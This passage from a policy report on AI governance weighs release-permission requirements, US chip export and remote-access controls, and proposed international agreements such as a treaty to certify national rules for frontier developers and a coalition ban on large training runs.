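In the worked example, requiring permission costs $399 million and prevents $500 million of harm. If a Chinese model would later cause the same harm without new defenses, the requirement is worth its cost only if defenders use the delay to prevent at least 80% of that harm. They might do so by repairing a known set of software flaws, but the seven-month delay seems too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

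Smaller countries have even less influence over the global risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict rules in the UK could deny people there the benefits of AI without greatly reducing the danger. It also argues that most of the economic gains will come from using AI, not from developing it. A country could therefore regulate developers fairly strictly without slowing its growth much, as long as the developers still offered their models there.

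Unpredictable restrictions can also create more rivals. After the June directive, an analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) said that sweeping controls risked pushing innovation abroad while China advanced. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and harmful to global safety. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, counted about 46 governments paying for some 135 projects to build their own AI capacity, and argued that the cutoff would encourage such efforts. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks damaged foreign trust in American technology companies, and he saw the same thing happening again. He wants Congress to create a proper structure for reviewing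 models. Allies might accept a published rule that applied to everyone more readily than a sudden order against foreigners.

### What chip controls do to the order

The United States already requires permission for some sales of the chips used to develop AI. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in late 2025 President Trump relaxed this by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

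Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to stop this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

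These controls affect the order of development earlier than a release gate does, because a company without enough chips cannot train the model. They apply whether or not the model would be dangerous. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, a gap that suggests how much difference chips can make.

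Chip controls could reduce the drawbacks of requiring American developers to get permission before release. If the American lead over China grew from seven months to a year, defenders would have five more months to prepare after an American reviewer stopped a dangerous model. But the controls don't require American developers to use the extra time for safety. If developers used all of it to build more powerful models, the controls would have determined which country reached a dangerous ability first without making that ability any safer.

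The controls also become less effective over time. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, smugglers get some chips through, and a country that cannot buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to make its own chips. China may also be less willing to discuss joint limits with a government that is trying to slow it down, although that government could offer access to chips in return.

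### Proposals for an international agreement

Belfield proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which would certify each country's rules for frontier developers. Under a second treaty, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. He thought the chip restriction might be easier to enforce than nuclear controls because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international control has six to 59.

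Belfield's agreement would let frontier development continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues want to stop it. In their proposal, the United States and China lead a coalition that:

1. bans training runs above 10^24 operations
2. requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations
3. tracks AI chips and keeps any group larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities
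4. forbids some research into better algorithms, since these could produce a dangerous model without a large training run.

The ban would start at one hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe. The halt might last for decades.

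Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and authoritarian rule would have some openings. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Somebody who puts that chance far lower, or who expects safety research to require studying powerful models, will think the agreement gives up far too much. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

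Verification may be less of an obstacle to a slowdown than it seems. Felix Choussat argues in AI Frontiers that the United States and China could begin one without waiting for tamper-proof chips, by giving joint auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in outside evaluators, on a much smaller scale. Admitting each other's inspectors would be far harder for the two governments, because the major AI companies also work for their armed forces.

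Diplomacy has not come close to any of these plans. All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027. During the preparations, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other participants put safety first. Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed as a forum for cooperation on innovation. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories work on securing supplies of chips and minerals. None of the agreements that Tanner and colleagues describe commits a country to hold back a model.
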